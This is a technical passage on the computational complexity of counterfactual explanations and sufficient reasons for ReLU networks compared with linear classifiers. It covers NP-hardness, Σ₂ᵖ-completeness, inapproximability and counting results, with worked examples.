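Barceló and colleagues turn a graph into a network by giving each vertex a yes/no feature, where 1 means that the vertex is in the set. The set is a vertex cover if "$x_u$ OR $x_v$" holds for every edge $(u,v)$, and they build a ReLU network that computes the AND of these conditions. The input to explain is all zeros, which represents the empty set and has label 0 as long as the graph has an edge. Flipping features adds vertices to the set, and the label changes to 1 exactly when the set becomes a vertex cover. A counterfactual within $k$ flips therefore exists if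 and only if the graph has a vertex cover with at most $k$ vertices.

For this formula, the general translation uses more layers than necessary. A network with one hidden layer is enough:

$$M(x) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \sum_{(u,v) \in E} \text{relu}(1 - x_u - x_v) = 0,$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. Each hidden unit outputs 1 if neither end of its edge is in the set and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the uncovered edges. The sum is never negative, so giving each unit an output weight of −1 and setting the final threshold at 0 produces the required label.

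On a triangle, with vertices 1, 2 and 3 and an edge between each pair, the network has three hidden units:

| Input | Edge 1–2 | Edge 1–3 | Edge 2–3 | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any single flip leaves the opposite edge uncovered, and any two flips cover all three edges. The nearest counterfactual is therefore two flips away, matching the size of the smallest vertex cover.

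This reduction shows that the query is NP-hard. It is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete, because one run of the network checks an altered input. The numbers inside the network stay short enough for this check, since each layer adds only a polynomial number of digits. The hardness does not require large weights or many layers, and every weight in the compact network is −1.

### Why sorting fails on these networks

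Sorting would still work on the triangle, because a linear classifier with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2 gives the same labels. It fails on a slightly larger graph, in which a centre $c$ has edges to three vertices $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and each $a_i$ also has an edge to its own outer vertex $b_i$.

This graph has six edges, so the sum at the all-zero input is 6. Flipping $c$ alone lowers it by 3, flipping any $a_i$ alone lowers it by 2, and flipping any $b_i$ alone lowers it by 1. Suppose we flip features in order from largest to smallest individual effect, starting with $c$, $a_1$ and $a_2$. These three flips lower the sum by only 5, although their individual effects total 7, because the edges from $c$ to $a_1$ and $a_2$ are each covered twice. The edge between $a_3$ and $b_3$ is still uncovered, so we need a fourth flip. The nearest counterfactual flips only $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$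 and leaves out $c$, the feature with the largest individual effect. Recomputing the effects after every flip does not help, because $c$ still comes first.

For networks built from graphs, a fast method is guaranteed to use at most twice as many flips as necessary. It picks any uncovered edge, flips both of its ends, and repeats until every edge is covered. The picked edges share no vertices, so every cover needs at least one flip for each of them, and the method uses two. On the graph above, it can use six flips instead of three.

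### From edges to larger sets

The guarantee of a factor of two depends on each hidden unit reading only two features. Suppose that a school has to hire teachers so that somebody can teach each of $n$ subjects. Let each feature stand for hiring one teacher, and let each subject have a hidden unit

$$\text{relu}\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in T_i} x_j\Big),$$

where $T_i$ is the set of teachers who can teach subject $i$. The unit outputs 0 as soon as the school hires one of them. With the same output rule as before, the label is 1 exactly when every subject has a teacher, and the nearest counterfactual to the all-zero input is the smallest possible staff.

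The *Hitting Set* problem is to choose as few elements as possible so that every set $T_i$ contains at least one of them. Vertex Cover is the special case in which every set has two elements. Hitting Set is called *Set Cover* when the input lists the subjects for each teacher instead of the teachers for each subject.

A natural method is to keep hiring the teacher who covers the most remaining subjects. This greedy method never hires more than about $\ln n$ times as many teachers as necessary. This is essentially the best possible guarantee, because *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) proves that approximating Set Cover to within a factor of $(1 - \varepsilon)\ln n$ is NP-hard for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

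The same limit applies to the network, because the number of flips equals the number of teachers. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find, for every ReLU network with $n$ hidden units, a counterfactual at most $(1 - \varepsilon)\ln n$ times as far away as the nearest one. The logarithm grows slowly, from about 6.9 for 1,000 hidden units to 13.8 for a million. But it grows without bound, so no such algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, such as changing at most ten times as many features as necessary.

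### The 2018 result for real-valued inputs

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, applied this reduction from Set Cover to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The size of the smallest alteration that changes the label measures how robust the classifier is. This is also the distance to the nearest counterfactual, but here the inputs are real numbers and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, known as the $\ell_1$ distance. Earlier work had shown that computing this kind of minimum exactly is hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates it to within a factor of $(1 - o(1))\ln n$ for networks with $n$ neurons, where $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

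The first proof is for yes/no inputs and uses the same hidden units as the school example. These units do not work for real-valued inputs, because fractional changes can flip the label with a smaller total change than whole ones. In the triangle network, setting all three features to 1/2 makes every hidden unit output $\text{relu}(1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12) = 0$. This flips the label with a total change of 1.5, which is less than 2, the size of the smallest vertex cover.

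To prevent this, Weng and colleagues first pass each of the $d$ inputs through a function that ignores intermediate values. With $\delta = 1/d$, it is

$$t_j = \text{relu}(u_j - 1 + \delta) - \text{relu}(\delta - u_j).$$

This equals $-\delta$ when the input $u_j$ is 0, rises to 0 at $u_j = \delta$, stays at 0 until $u_j = 1 - \delta$, then rises to $\delta$ at $u_j = 1$. The rest of the network takes the largest $t_j$ for each subject, then the smallest of these over all subjects. The output is positive only if every subject has a teacher whose input exceeds $1 - 1/d$. Each such teacher's input must therefore change by nearly a full unit, and the smallest alteration is at least $1 - 1/d$ times the size of the smallest set cover. This factor approaches 1 as $d$ grows, so the logarithmic limit also applies to real-valued inputs. The complexity of finding the exact minimum for continuous features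 depends on the choice of distance.

A stronger corollary in the paper also rules out some algorithms that take much longer than polynomial time. It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, so it is no longer supported after the 2026 3-SAT algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier. The main result is unaffected because it assumes only that P ≠ NP.

### When a counterfactual may not exist

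In the Vertex Cover and Hitting Set networks, finding a counterfactual is easy, and the only difficulty is keeping the change small. Setting all $n$ features to 1 always changes the label, so an algorithm can fall back on this counterfactual, which uses at most $n$ times as many flips as necessary.

In a general ReLU network, even finding any counterfactual can be hard. A ReLU network can represent any logical formula, labeling an input 1 if it makes the formula true and 0 otherwise. Suppose we run this network on an arbitrary input. If the label is 1, the input satisfies the formula. If the label is 0, a counterfactual exists exactly when some other input satisfies the formula. Deciding whether a counterfactual exists therefore solves the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. For a linear classifier, it only requires comparing the total of the positive scores with the margin.

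This rules out approximation by any factor. Suppose an algorithm could return a counterfactual within some fixed multiple of the nearest one's distance, whenever one exists. It would find a counterfactual in every network that has one, and so it would solve satisfiability. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues state that no bounded approximation exists for the smallest contrastive reason of a neural network's decision unless P = NP. They prove a related lemma with an all-ones input and a dataset that contains only the all-zeros point. Changed features take their values from that dataset, so a contrastive reason is a set of features that makes the formula true when they switch from one to zero. Finding any such set, however large, settles whether the formula is satisfiable.

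### The usual objective is no easier

In practice, many programs do not insist on a change of label. They minimise a sum of two penalties, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017:

$$\big(h(z) - y\big)^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{cost}(x, z).$$

Here $h(z)$ is the network's output for the altered input $z$, $y$ is the desired output, and $\lambda$ sets how much the size of the change matters. This objective assigns a value to every input, even one that fails to produce the desired output, so one might hope that a good approximation is easier to find.

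Artelt and colleagues proved in 2026 that, unless P = NP, even approximating the distance to the nearest counterfactual is hard for ReLU networks with yes/no inputs, one hidden layer and $n$ units in all. For any polynomial $p$, no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a factor $2^{p(n)}$ of the smallest distance. The distance can be any function with a polynomial bound, such as the number of flipped inputs.

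Their proof starts from 3-SAT, in which the formula is a list of clauses such as "NOT $x_1$ OR $x_2$ OR NOT $x_3$", all of which must hold. The network has two input features for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". Its hidden units apply penalties of size $B$, where $B$ is a large number:

- Each clause has a unit that outputs $B$ if none of the three features that would satisfy the clause is 1, and 0 otherwise.
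- Each variable has a unit that outputs $B$ if its "true" and "false" features are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

The clause units are the same as in the Hitting Set network, but scaled up by $B$, and the variable units penalize contradictory choices. The network adds up the penalties, so its output is 0 if the input describes a satisfying assignment and at least $B$ otherwise. The desired output is $y = 0$, the starting input is all zeros, and $\lambda$ is 1.

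Suppose there are 100 input features, we measure a change by the number of flips, and an algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor of $2^{20}$, about a million, of the best value. Let $B$ be 10,241. If the formula is satisfiable, the best value is at most 100, so the algorithm must return an input with a value of at most $100 \cdot 2^{20} = 10{,}240^2$. Any input that does not describe a satisfying assignment has a squared error of at least $10{,}241^2$, which is too large. The algorithm must therefore return a satisfying assignment whenever one exists. A larger factor requires a larger $B$, but even a number as large as $2^{p(n)}$ has only about $p(n)$ binary digits, so a program can still write down the network in polynomial time.

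The exponential factor therefore reflects how large a penalty can be written into the weights. Trained networks do not have weights with thousands of digits, so the theorem does not imply that a search on a trained network will miss the best value by such a factor. Finding any counterfactual at all is hard even with small weights, because the circuit-copying construction needs only small ones. Artelt and colleagues also prove the same inapproximability for averages of decision trees and for nearest-neighbour models.

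### What this means for heuristic search

The most popular programs for finding counterfactuals are heuristics. Gradient methods repeatedly adjust the input in the direction that reduces the objective fastest. Evolutionary methods, the usual choice for categorical features and for models without a gradient, keep a set of candidate inputs, change and combine them at random, and retain the best. Artelt and colleagues note that existing methods usually return a valid counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the best one.

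The hardness results imply that, unless P = NP, no fast method can have such a guarantee for all ReLU networks with discrete inputs. For evolutionary methods, which use random choices, this conclusion requires the slightly stronger assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithms either. Specialists widely believe this too.

A search for the nearest counterfactual can stop at a poor answer. Suppose the graph is a star, with one centre joined by edges to 100 outer vertices. In the corresponding network, flipping the centre alone changes the label. Flipping all 100 outer vertices also changes it, and undoing any one of those flips changes it back. A search that reaches this second answer and tries to improve it only by undoing single flips will report 100 changes, although one is enough.

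If a search returns a counterfactual, running the network on it once confirms that it is valid, though a nearer one may exist. A search that finds nothing does not prove that no counterfactual exists, so a bank whose program fails to find a successful change to an application has no grounds to tell the applicant that no change would help.

However, these are worst-case results, so they do not show that heuristics perform badly on the networks people train. Artelt and colleagues write that users of evolutionary methods cannot expect even a "good" approximation, which goes further than their proof. They also call for research on average-case performance and note that heuristics often end in local minima whose explanations are still useful. Small changes are also easier to find than the general result suggests. With 100 yes/no features, there are 166,750 ways to change one to three of them,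 and a computer can try them all.

The exponential result does not cover continuous features, to which gradient methods are best suited. Artelt and colleagues say that for many of these methods it is unclear how close to optimal the explanations are. Weng and colleagues computed guaranteed lower bounds on the smallest alteration, and on networks small enough for an exact solver these were within a factor of two to three of the true value. For larger networks, they could only compare the bounds with the alterations that attack programs found. On a two-layer network for handwritten digits, the smallest alteration had an average $\ell_1$ distance of at least 5.1, and the attacks averaged 17.3. On a seven-layer network for small colour photographs, the figures were 0.86 and 22.2, so the attacks may have been close to the minimum or as much as 25 times above it.

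## Why are small sufficient reasons harder still for a ReLU network?

A single run of a ReLU network can confirm a counterfactual, but a sufficient reason must hold for every possible setting of the features it leaves out. For a linear classifier, sorting the scores is enough to check a proposed reason, find a minimal one, or find a minimum one. For a ReLU network, these three tasks differ in difficulty.

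### Checking a proposed reason

A single completion with the other label refutes a proposed reason, so the checking problem is in coNP. Barceló and colleagues prove that it is also coNP-hard, by a reduction from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever values its variables take. The reduction has three steps:

1. Build a ReLU network that simulates the formula, with one feature per variable.
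2. Run it on the all-zeros input. If the label is 0, the formula is not a tautology.
3. If the label is 1, check whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for it.

When no features are fixed, every input is a completion, so the empty set is sufficient exactly when the network always outputs 1, meaning the formula is a tautology. For example, "$x_1$ OR NOT $x_2$" is true at (0, 0) but false at (0, 1), so the empty set is not a sufficient reason in its network.

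A reason that fixes fewer features leaves more completions to check. In a network with 20 binary features, a reason that fixes 15 leaves 32 completions, and one that fixes 5 leaves 32,768. The short reasons people most want therefore take the most work to check by enumeration.

The alternative to enumeration is a neural network verifier, a program also used to prove safety properties of networks. It takes a network and linear conditions on its input and output, and decides whether any input satisfies them all. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, show how to use a verifier to check whether $S$ is sufficient. The input conditions fix each feature in $S$ at its current value, and the output condition requires some other class to score higher than the current one. $S$ is sufficient exactly when the verifier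 finds no such input.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the same check as NP-complete instead of coNP-complete. The check is NP-complete if "yes" means that a violating completion exists, and coNP-complete if "yes" means that none exists. A fast algorithm for either version would also solve the other quickly.

### Finding a minimal reason

Freeing features one at a time, as described earlier for linear classifiers, also finds a minimal reason for a ReLU network if there is a way to check sufficiency. Bassan and colleagues' version, in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, starts with a set $S$ of all features and removes each one in turn if $S$ is still sufficient without it.

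Consider a network that computes "$x_3$ OR ($x_1$ AND $x_2$)" on the input (1, 1, 1), which has label 1. If the algorithm tries the features in the order 1, 2, 3, it runs as follows:

| Feature tried | Set to check | Sufficient? | $S$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 3} | yes | {2, 3} |
| 2 | {3} | yes | {3} |
| 3 | empty set | no, (0, 0, 0) has label 0 | {3} |

The algorithm tries each feature only once, yet no feature in the final set can be removed without losing sufficiency. This is because sufficiency is *monotone*: adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, since every completion of the larger set is also a completion of the smaller one. Suppose the algorithm keeps feature $i$ because its current set $S$ would not be sufficient without $i$. The final set is a subset of $S$, so if the final set were sufficient without $i$, $S$ would be too, which contradicts the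 earlier check.

The argument applies to any classifier, but only if the reason must preserve the decision in every completion. Bassan and colleagues note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that monotonicity fails for reasons that need only preserve the decision with a certain probability.

With $n$ features, the algorithm makes $n$ checks, so with a fast verifier it can find a minimal reason with little extra computation. Without one, finding a minimal reason is still intractable if P ≠ NP. If a network gives every input the same label, its only minimal reason is the empty set, and for any other network the empty set is not sufficient. An algorithm that always found a minimal reason in polynomial time could therefore recognise tautologies in polynomial time.

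### How far a minimal reason can be from the minimum

If the deletion algorithm starts with feature 3 in the example above, it removes that feature and then has to keep both of the others. It returns {1, 2}, which is minimal but twice as large as {3}.

The gap can be much larger, as in the earlier example with two blocks of features. If the network outputs 1 when the first 99 features are all 1 or when feature 100 is 1, then the all-ones input has one minimal reason with 99 features and another with only one, a ratio of 99. With $n$ features, the ratio cannot exceed $n - 1$ when the minimum reason has at least one feature, because a minimal reason containing all $n$ features would be the only reason.

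In this network the deletion algorithm returns the large reason only if it tries feature 100 first, so a retry in a different order would probably fix the mistake. In some other networks, a retry is much less likely to help. Suppose a network has 440 features and outputs 1 when the first 40 are all 1 or when at least 300 of the other 400 are 1. On the all-ones input, the first 40 features are the minimum reason. The algorithm finds them only if it frees more than 100 of the other features before it tries any of the 40. Otherwise it frees one of the 40, after which it can free the remaining 39 as well, and it ends with 300 features. In a random order, the chance of finding the minimum is about one in 60,000.

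### Why the minimum reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete

The minimum-reason query is in Σ₂ᵖ. To prove that it is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard, Barceló and colleagues start from a problem about logical formulas that Christopher Umans had proved Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, where each term is an AND of variables or negated variables. An *implicant* is a set of variable values that makes the formula true whatever the remaining variables are, which is the same as a sufficient reason for label 1. In Umans's problem, *Shortest Implicant Core*, the input is a DNF formula, one of its implicants (called the core), and a number $k$. The question is whether some $k$ or fewer of the core's values form an implicant on their own.

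This is almost the minimum-reason query, except that the shorter implicant must come from the core, while a sufficient reason can use any feature. A direct translation into a network does not enforce that restriction, so it can give the wrong answer.

The formula $x_3$ OR ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) shows that Umans's question and the minimum-reason query can have different answers. Let the core be $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and let $k = 1$. The answer to Umans's question is no, because neither value is enough alone. The formula is false at (1, 0, 0) and at (0, 1, 0). But for a network that computes the formula, feature 3 alone is a sufficient reason on the input (1, 1, 1), so the answer to the minimum-reason query is yes.

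Setting feature 3 to 0 in the input would remove the unwanted reason here, but this does not work in general. Consider the formula

$$(a \text{ AND } b \text{ AND } z) \;\text{ OR }\; (c \text{ AND } d \text{ AND NOT } z) \;\text{ OR }\; (a \text{ AND } b \text{ AND } c \text{ AND } d),$$

with the core $a = b = c = d = 1$ and $k = 3$. No three values from the core are enough. But if the input has $z = 1$, then $\{a, b, z\}$ is a sufficient reason of size 3, and if it has $z = 0$, then $\{c, d, z\}$ is one. Both choices for $z$ give the wrong answer.

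Barceló and colleagues instead make the outside variables too expensive to use. They replace each variable outside the core with $k + 1$ separate copies and write out the formula $k + 1$ times, so that each version uses its own copies but all versions share the core variables. The new formula is the AND of all the versions. In the example with $k = 1$, feature 3 splits into $x_3'$ and $x_3''$, and the new formula is

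$$\big(x_3' \text{ OR } (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2)\big) \;\text{ AND }\; \big(x_3'' \text{ OR } (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2)\big).$$

The input is now (1, 1, 1, 1), with the features in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3', x_3''$. No single feature is sufficient any more:

| Only fixed feature | Completion with label 0 before the split | Completion with label 0 after the split |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
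| $x_2$ | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| $x_3$, or one of its copies | none | (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Fixing both copies of $x_3$ is still sufficient, but that takes two features and $k$ is 1. The answer to the minimum-reason query is now no, as it should be.

The general proof has two directions. In the first, suppose that at most $k$ core values form an implicant of the original formula. These values make every version true, because the versions differ only in the names of variables outside the core. The same values are therefore a sufficient reason for the network.

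Conversely, suppose the network has a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features. Each copy of an outside variable belongs to only one version, so the reason can fix copies in at most $k$ of the $k + 1$ versions, leaving at least one version with none of its copies fixed. That version is true in every completion, so the core values in the reason are enough to make it true. Those values are therefore an implicant of the original formula, and there are at most $k$ of them.

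The new formula is no longer in DNF, but a ReLU network can still compute it, because ReLU units can simulate any circuit. The construction stays polynomial in size. If $k$ is at least the size of the core, the answer is trivially yes, so the construction uses the copies only for smaller $k$.

### What the second level adds

One call to a satisfiability solver can in principle find a nearby counterfactual, and one call can also check a proposed reason.

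There is no obvious way to answer the minimum-reason query with one call to a satisfiability solver. The solver looks for values that make a formula true, and this formula would have to state that the decision holds in every completion. Writing that out directly takes one copy of the network per completion. With 10 of 100 features fixed, that is $2^{90}$ copies, or more than $10^{27}$. A program therefore has to choose the candidate sets itself and call the solver on each one. There are about 19 trillion sets of at most 10 features out of 100.

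A program can skip many of these sets by using the duality between sufficient and contrastive reasons. Each failed check produces a completion with the other label, and every sufficient reason must include at least one of the features that this completion changes. The program can therefore propose a smallest set that includes at least one feature from each change found so far. If that set passes the check, it is a minimum reason, because any smaller set would miss at least one of the changes entirely. This may take only a few rounds on a particular network. *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, by Bassan and colleagues, states that the minimum-reason query requires exponentially many verification queries and is infeasible even with a verifier. The completeness result supports the slightly weaker conclusion that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial number of queries is enough in the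 worst case.

The search over sets is hard even when checking is easy. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues study *baseline* sufficient reasons, for which the free features all switch to fixed reference values instead of varying freely. One run of the network is then enough to check a set, but finding a minimum set is still NP-complete. Their proof takes a formula $\varphi$ that is false when all its $n$ variables are 1 and builds a network for

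$$\varphi \;\text{ OR }\; (x_1 \text{ AND} \dots \text{AND } x_n).$$

The input is all ones and the reference values are all zeros. Freeing any feature sets it to 0, which makes the second part of the formula false, so the label stays 1 only if the resulting assignment satisfies $\varphi$. A baseline reason with at most $n - 1$ features therefore exists exactly when $\varphi$ is satisfiable. Finding a small ordinary sufficient reason involves both this search and a coNP-complete check of each candidate.

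### What the separations assume

If P ≠ NP, all three tasks are harder for ReLU networks than for linear classifiers. No stronger assumption is needed, even for the minimum reason, which belongs to a higher class. If P equalled NP, each check would take polynomial time, so finding a set that passes the check would be an NP problem and would also take polynomial time.

Stronger assumptions are necessary only to separate the minimum reason from the easier queries about ReLU networks:

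| Claim about ReLU networks | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Checking a reason, finding a minimal one and finding a minimum one are all harder than for linear classifiers | P ≠ NP |
| The minimum-reason query is not in NP | NP ≠ coNP |
| No polynomial number of solver calls is always enough to find a minimum reason | some problem in Σ₂ᵖ is not solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle |

The assumption NP ≠ coNP matters because, if NP equalled coNP, every sufficient reason would have a short proof of its sufficiency. A small set and its proof would then form a certificate, so the query would be in NP. Each assumption in the table implies the ones above it, and specialists generally believe all three.

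### Approximation does not help

A user might accept a reason that is a few times larger than necessary. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) reports that approximating Shortest Implicant Core to within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard for any $\varepsilon > 0$, where $n$ is the size of the input. This factor can't be made much larger, because returning the whole core gives a factor of at most $n$ whenever the shortest implicant is not empty.

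In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues transfer this result to ReLU networks with $n$ features. They prove that approximating the minimum sufficient reason to within a factor of $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The exponent drops from 1 to 1/2 because of the copies. A formula with $n$ variables may need up to $n$ copies of each outside variable, which gives a network with up to $n^2$ features, and

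$$(n^2)^{1/2-\varepsilon} = n^{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

An algorithm that achieved the smaller factor on the network would therefore achieve a factor already ruled out for the original formula. For scale, the square root of 10,000 is 100, but the theorem describes growth and does not set a limit for any particular network size.

Because the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, this limit applies even to programs that have a perfect solver, such as the deletion algorithm. Under the last assumption in the table, no polynomial-time rule for ordering the features can guarantee that the algorithm's result is within this factor of the minimum on every network, even if the rule can also call the solver.

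Without a solver, the limit is stricter still, and the tautology problem is enough to show it. Take a formula $F$ that is true when all its variables are 0. Make $m$ copies of it with separate variables, add one new variable $z$, and build a network for

$$z \;\text{ AND }\; F(\text{copy } 1) \;\text{ AND} \dots \text{AND }\; F(\text{copy } m).$$

Let the input have $z = 1$ and all other features 0, so its label is 1. If $F$ is a tautology, $z$ alone is a sufficient reason. Otherwise, a sufficient reason must include $z$ and at least one feature from each of the $m$ copies, because an entirely free copy could take values that make $F$ false. The minimum size is therefore either 1 or at least $m + 1$, so an algorithm that always found a sufficient reason within a factor of $m$ of the minimum size could decide whether $F$ is a tautology. With enough copies, this means that no polynomial-time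 algorithm can guarantee a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for networks with $n$ features, unless P = NP.

Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that these limits do not directly determine how long heuristics take in practice. They avoid the search by training the network to produce reasons itself. The network has a second output that marks a set of features, and training penalises it for marking many features and for changing its prediction when the unmarked features change. In the version meant for exact reasons, training uses an attack that searches a limited range for values of the unmarked features that change the prediction. The attack can miss such values, so proving that a marked set is sufficient still requires the coNP-complete check.

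## Do linear classifiers keep their advantage when explanations involve counting or probability?

Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons depend on extreme cases, such as the smallest change or the worst completion, which can be read directly from a linear classifier's feature scores. Sorting the features does not give a completion count, because the count depends on every completion.

The six-feature classifier from earlier, with weights (5, 4, −3, 2, 1, −1) and threshold 5, gives the input (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) the label 1. It is small enough to count by hand:

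| Features fixed at their current values | Completions with label 1 | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 29 of 64 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 21 of 32 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 24 of 32 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 15 of 16 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 2 | 16 of 16 | 1 |

### Why exact counting is hard for both families

Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is #P-complete for linear classifiers by a reduction from *knapsack counting*, the problem of counting the subsets of a list of numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ whose total is at most $k$. A linear classifier with these numbers as weights and a threshold of $k + 1$ gives label 1 to exactly the subsets whose total exceeds $k$. Subtracting its completion count from $2^n$ therefore gives the number of subsets whose total is at most $k$.

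An example with pairs of people shows why knapsack counting is hard. Counting the ways to divide a group into compatible pairs is #P-complete, as Leslie Valiant proved in 1979. Suppose that there are four people, A, B, C and D, and that every two of them are compatible except A and D. Give each compatible pair a number with one digit per person, with a 1 for each member of the pair:

| Pair | A and B | C and D | A and C | B and D | B and C |
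|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1100 | 0011 | 1010 | 0101 | 0110 |

A set of pairs includes everyone exactly once if its numbers add up to 1111. Two sets do, AB with CD and AC with BD. We can also get this answer by counting completions for a linear classifier with these five weights. Subtracting the count with threshold 1112 from the count with threshold 1111 gives the number of sets that total exactly 1111. For 100 people, the weights have 100 digits.

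For ReLU networks, the proof is shorter. A network can compute any logical formula, so its completion count with no features fixed is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. Counting these is the standard #P-complete problem. The problem is hard even without long weights, because counting the vertex covers of a graph is also #P-complete, and the networks for that problem have only weights of −1. The triangle network from earlier is an example. It gives label 1 to four of its eight inputs, which are the vertex covers of the triangle.

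### Small integer weights

Linear classifiers regain an advantage when their weights are small integers. Suppose feature 1 is fixed in the six-feature example. The most favourable completion has a sum of 12, which is 7 above the threshold. Switching features 2 to 6 away from their most favourable values lowers the sum by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the label stays 1 as long as the total reduction is at most 7. The task is therefore to count the subsets of these five reductions that add up to at most 7.

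Let $D_i(C)$ be the number of subsets of the first $i$ costs with a total of at most $C$. Each subset either leaves out the cost $c_i$ or includes it, so

$$D_i(C) = D_{i-1}(C) + D_{i-1}(C - c_i),$$

where the last term is 0 if $C < c_i$. This rule fills in a table row by row, a method called dynamic programming:

| Costs used so far | C = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
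| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |

The last entry is 24, which matches the count by hand. With 100 features and weights of at most 1,000, the table has about ten million entries, which a computer fills in almost at once. With the 100-digit weights of the pairing example, the table would need more than $10^{99}$ columns. Theorists call such an algorithm *pseudo-polynomial* because its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in their number of digits. Barceló and colleagues point out that counting for ReLU networks stays #P-complete even when all the weights are small integers.

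### Relative and additive error

Barceló and colleagues show that one can still approximate the count for a linear classifier with long weights, using a known method for knapsack counting. For any chosen $\varepsilon$, this deterministic method returns a number within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the true count, in time polynomial in the input length and $1/\varepsilon$.

One way to do this is to index the table by count instead of capacity. For each count, the algorithm stores the smallest capacity $C$ that allows at least that many subsets. It keeps only counts on a grid where each is $1 + \varepsilon/n$ times the one before. Rounding to this grid once per feature gives a total error of about $\varepsilon$. With 100 features and an error of 1%, the grid has about 700,000 levels, however many digits the weights have.

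ReLU networks have no such method under standard assumptions. An answer with a small relative error must be zero when the true count is zero and positive otherwise, so it would show whether a formula encoded in the network is satisfiable. Not even a randomised method can exist unless NP equals RP, a class of problems with fast randomised algorithms. For a linear classifier, checking the most favourable completion is enough to tell whether the count is zero.

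The contrast largely disappears if an *additive* error is acceptable, meaning that the estimated proportion may be off by some fixed amount $t$. One can then draw $M$ random completions, run the model on each, and report the share with label 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, the estimate is within $t$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \gamma$ if

$$M \ge \frac{1}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

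About 26,500 samples are enough to get within one percentage point with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features or the type of model. A bank can therefore estimate what share of completions with a missed payment its classifier approves using the same number of samples for a network as for a linear classifier, although each run of the network takes longer.

Sampling cannot replace exact counting where rare cases matter. If a network with 100 features gives label 1 to only one input, random samples will almost certainly miss it. The estimated share of inputs with label 1 will then be zero, which is accurate to within any useful additive error but does not prove that label 1 is impossible.

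### Reasons that hold with high probability

A few odd completions can make a sufficient reason very long. A *δ-sufficient reason* only has to preserve the decision with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr_z\big[M(z) = M(x)\big] \ge \delta,$$

where $z$ is a random completion of $x$ on $S$, with each free feature decided by a fair coin toss. With $\delta = 1$ this is an ordinary sufficient reason. In the six-feature example, feature 1 alone is a 0.75-sufficient reason, and {1, 3}, which is not sufficient, is a 0.9-sufficient reason.

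A reason can be much shorter if it is allowed a tiny chance of failure. In the earlier 1,000-feature example by Subercaseaux and colleagues, every sufficient reason needs at least 251 features. But if only the first feature is fixed, which has by far the largest weight, the label stays 1 as long as at least 250 of the other 999 features are 1. When coin tosses set those features, about 500 of them are 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so getting fewer than 250 is extremely unlikely. The paper concludes that the first feature alone is a 0.999999-sufficient reason, which is a cautious figure because Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of failure below $10^{-54}$.

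Finding the exact size of a minimum δ-sufficient reason is hard even for a linear classifier. The size is 0 if the decision holds with probability at least $\delta$ when no features are fixed. In the six-feature example, this is true for $\delta = 29/64$ but not for $\delta = 30/64$. An algorithm that computes the minimum size could therefore be used to find the exact completion count by binary search on $\delta$, in about $n$ steps. Subercaseaux and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm computes the size exactly unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time.

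### Sorting still chooses the features

For linear classifiers, the only difficulty is computing the probabilities. Choosing which features to fix is as easy as before. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that no choice of $k$ features gives a higher probability than the $k$ features with the highest scores.

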